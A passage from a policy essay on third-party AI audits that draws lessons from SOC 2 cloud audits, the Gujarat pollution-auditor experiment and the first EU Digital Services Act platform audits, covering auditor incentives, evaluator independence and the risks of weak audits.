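Contracts also create less pressure for AI audits than for cloud audits. SOC 2 spread because customers who stood to lose from a security failure could refuse to sign without a report. Many of the people an AI system can harm are not customers. A school may notice if the tutor teaches bad arithmetic, but a rejected job applicant has no contract with the maker of the hiring tool, and the victims of a biological attack have none with the AI developer. Cloud security failures can also harm people who are not customers,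 such as the applicants whose data the hiring tool stores, but privacy laws and lawsuits make the customer bear some of those losses. Where the law does not do this for AI, customers have little reason to demand an audit to protect others.

Under SOC 2, each customer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This also works for the tutor if the risk falls on the school, but not for a frontier model that might help cause a pandemic, because no customer can accept that risk for everyone else.

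### Cloud standards also began immature

One reply is that critics are comparing a new field with an older one. Even the cloud schemes are fairly young, and FedRAMP and AICPA are still rewriting their rules. Cloud customers would have had no reports if they had waited for perfect standards, and the standard-setters learned what to fix from seeing the standards used.

This is persuasive for the parts of AI assurance that resemble cloud assurance. Auditors will probably get better at checking who can change a model, and criteria for testing accuracy in one well-defined use could mature in the same way. CDT notes that current proposals range from assuring simple systems in such uses to testing complex systems with many possible uses. Experience with the simple systems may not help much with the complex ones.

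Time will not settle every dispute about criteria either. Security experts mostly agreed on what a break-in was and needed better ways to prevent one, but people who disagree about whether a hiring tool should equalise selection rates between groups disagree about fairness, and more audits will not resolve that. SOC 2's history is also less encouraging than the reply suggests. Template reports spread after the criteria had matured, and better criteria did not remove the auditor's incentive to please the client.

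### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on that incentive comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment conducted with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and files the readings with the regulator.

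The rules already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator remove auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

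The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
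4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old rules, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the other plants without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. False reports of compliance were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less common under the new rules.

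Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two sets and still found more truthful reporting under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had improved most.

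The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped on their own. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or places.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old arrangement closely resembles those in SOC 2, New York and Illinois, where the client chooses the auditor and can look for a more lenient one the next year. Gujarat also had safeguards similar to those behind California's register of auditors, but they did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants still controlled their auditors' income.

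Gujarat's rechecks would be easy to copy for some AI audits. A second assessor could compare the same test log with the release date, or rerun a bias calculation on the same data. If the developer kept the exact version of a model, another laboratory could repeat its safety tests. But Gujarat had instruments that measured the pollutants and a legal limit to compare the readings with. No instrument can check an assessor's conclusion that a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable, so there would be no measure of accuracy on which to base a bonus.

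Random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms served the plants, and more wanted to take part than the researchers could use. Frontier AI has only a few developers and a few qualified evaluators, some of whom have close ties to particular companies, so very few might be eligible for random assignment.

A central fund looks more practical. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the current funding of assessors unsustainable. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would provide accreditation and funding and protect assessors' independence.

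But the client would still have some influence even if someone else paid. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from accepting payment that depends on their findings and from having any other significant business with the company. Accenture, which sells help with deploying AI, might struggle to meet the second condition at Anthropic.

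Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, that the Forum's more detailed independence rules still leave large gaps. For instance, they don't cover pending job offers, and they cannot stop an evaluator from worrying that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. By contrast, a plant in Gujarat could not refuse its assigned auditor. A law guaranteeing access to unreleased models might therefore do more for the independence of evaluators that depend on such access than changing who pays them.

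The experiment also relied on a regulator that acted on what it learned. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. A truthful report on an AI company may have much less effect if nobody with comparable powers reads it.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already applies financial-style auditing to algorithms. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population. Every year, these companies must assess "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI will need these audits too.

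Nineteen services published audits in the first round, in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The audits that Solarova and colleagues examined followed ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard described earlier, so they are a fairly direct test of whether the accountants' approach suits algorithms.

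Auditors left some of the most important questions out of their audits. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating them. EY argued that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. Holznagel sees no legal basis for this and points out that an investigation is a reason for auditors to examine those provisions more closely.

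EY's reports also disclaimed any assurance on how the platforms' algorithms were designed, operated or monitored, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. Most auditors checked that the platform had a process for systemic risk and had followed it, but not whether the platform had found the right risks.

The audit criteria often came from the platform. For Facebook, EY copied out the law and added management's definitions of the law's vague terms, so it was checking the company against the company's own reading of the law. Facebook had decided, for example, that "timely" handling of a complaint meant within 72 hours.

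Solarova and colleagues compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which differed in what they established about the same requirement. The DSA requires platforms that offer several recommendation settings to let users switch between them. For YouTube, EY reported that it had changed the settings and seen the recommendations change. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG told TikTok that it could not get enough evidence to say whether the settings had worked throughout the year.

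TikTok received a negative conclusion where its auditor admitted this limit, while the other platforms passed, apparently with no better evidence. An auditor who hides uncertainty could therefore please clients more than one who admits it. The comparison covers only four reports, and the confidential versions may contain more detail. But DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar pattern in audits of the rules on influencers' advertising, where all eight platforms passed although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently.

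Holznagel does not regard disagreement among auditors as a flaw in itself. If auditors explained how they read the law, their differences could help regulators and courts settle what it requires. That benefit is lost when auditors adopt the client's definition or do not disclose their own. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) reports that shared methods for assessing systemic risk are still missing.

An auditor could also learn more by testing. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and watch how the algorithm responds. To check compliance with the ban on targeting children with profiling-based advertising, an auditor could create accounts for fictional teenagers with different interests and compare the advertisements they receive. Relying on the platform's own explanations is risky. In one earlier study, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending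 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

An auditor that finds a problem must recommend a remedy, and the platform must publish a report on what it has done in response. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. X declined to follow its recommendations, saying they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision, and then replaced FTI with BDO. Albert reports that BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically, but here the change removed the critical findings from the next report.

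A platform can also keep its auditor but ignore its findings. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. FTI, its auditor, rated the platform's protection of minors non-compliant for the second year running.

KPMG (2026), which audits some of these platforms, calculates that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the first two rounds of audits, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Yet Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts negative opinions for 19 of the 21 services that published second-round audits. Both can be right because each audit covers many obligations, and a service can fail overall because of one of them. Some of the improvement may reflect better compliance, but a case like X's also lowers the count of negative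 opinions by replacing them with no opinion.

### Whether to start with weak audits

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built assessment system could miss the most consequential ways AI creates risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. A useful assessment must avoid all three failures, and existing schemes have trouble with each of them.

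CDT cites New York's law, whose scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Illinois covers single disasters but not small harms spread across many people, such as a model that gives slightly worse medical advice to a million people. California's SB 813 will let a company cite its audit in court, and the FRONTIER Act would shield even a careless assessor from most lawsuits. A weak audit could then leave someone injured by an AI system worse off than no audit at all.

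In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them had become mostly a formality. An honest auditor's report would probably have received no more attention than a false one. The case suggests that weak audits can lead a regulator to disregard honest ones too, whereas critics usually worry that weak audits will mislead people.

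Imperfect audits can still produce the evidence needed to improve them. Outsiders could not easily have objected to Facebook's 72-hour definition until the audit published it. The researchers in Gujarat could count false reports because auditors had to file specific numbers that others could remeasure. In New York, published ratios let outsiders find the missing data and the random-number test. Colorado repealed its assessment requirement too early to learn anything from it.

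A weak audit is therefore easier to defend if it states what the assessor left out and enough of it is published for others to check. New York's audits do reasonably well by this standard, and Illinois's might, depending on the redactions. California's privacy assessments do badly because the public sees none of them. Somebody must also be able to change the rules in response to the evidence, as Gujarat's regulator did for the experiment.

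The consequences of a weak audit also depend on the kind of harm. If a bias audit misses something one year, auditors can look for it the next, though applicants may be wrongly rejected in the meantime. When the risk is catastrophic, the disaster itself could be the first clear proof that the audit was too weak. Illinois can reasonably begin by checking whether developers keep their promises, provided that nobody treats a favourable report as evidence that the models are safe.
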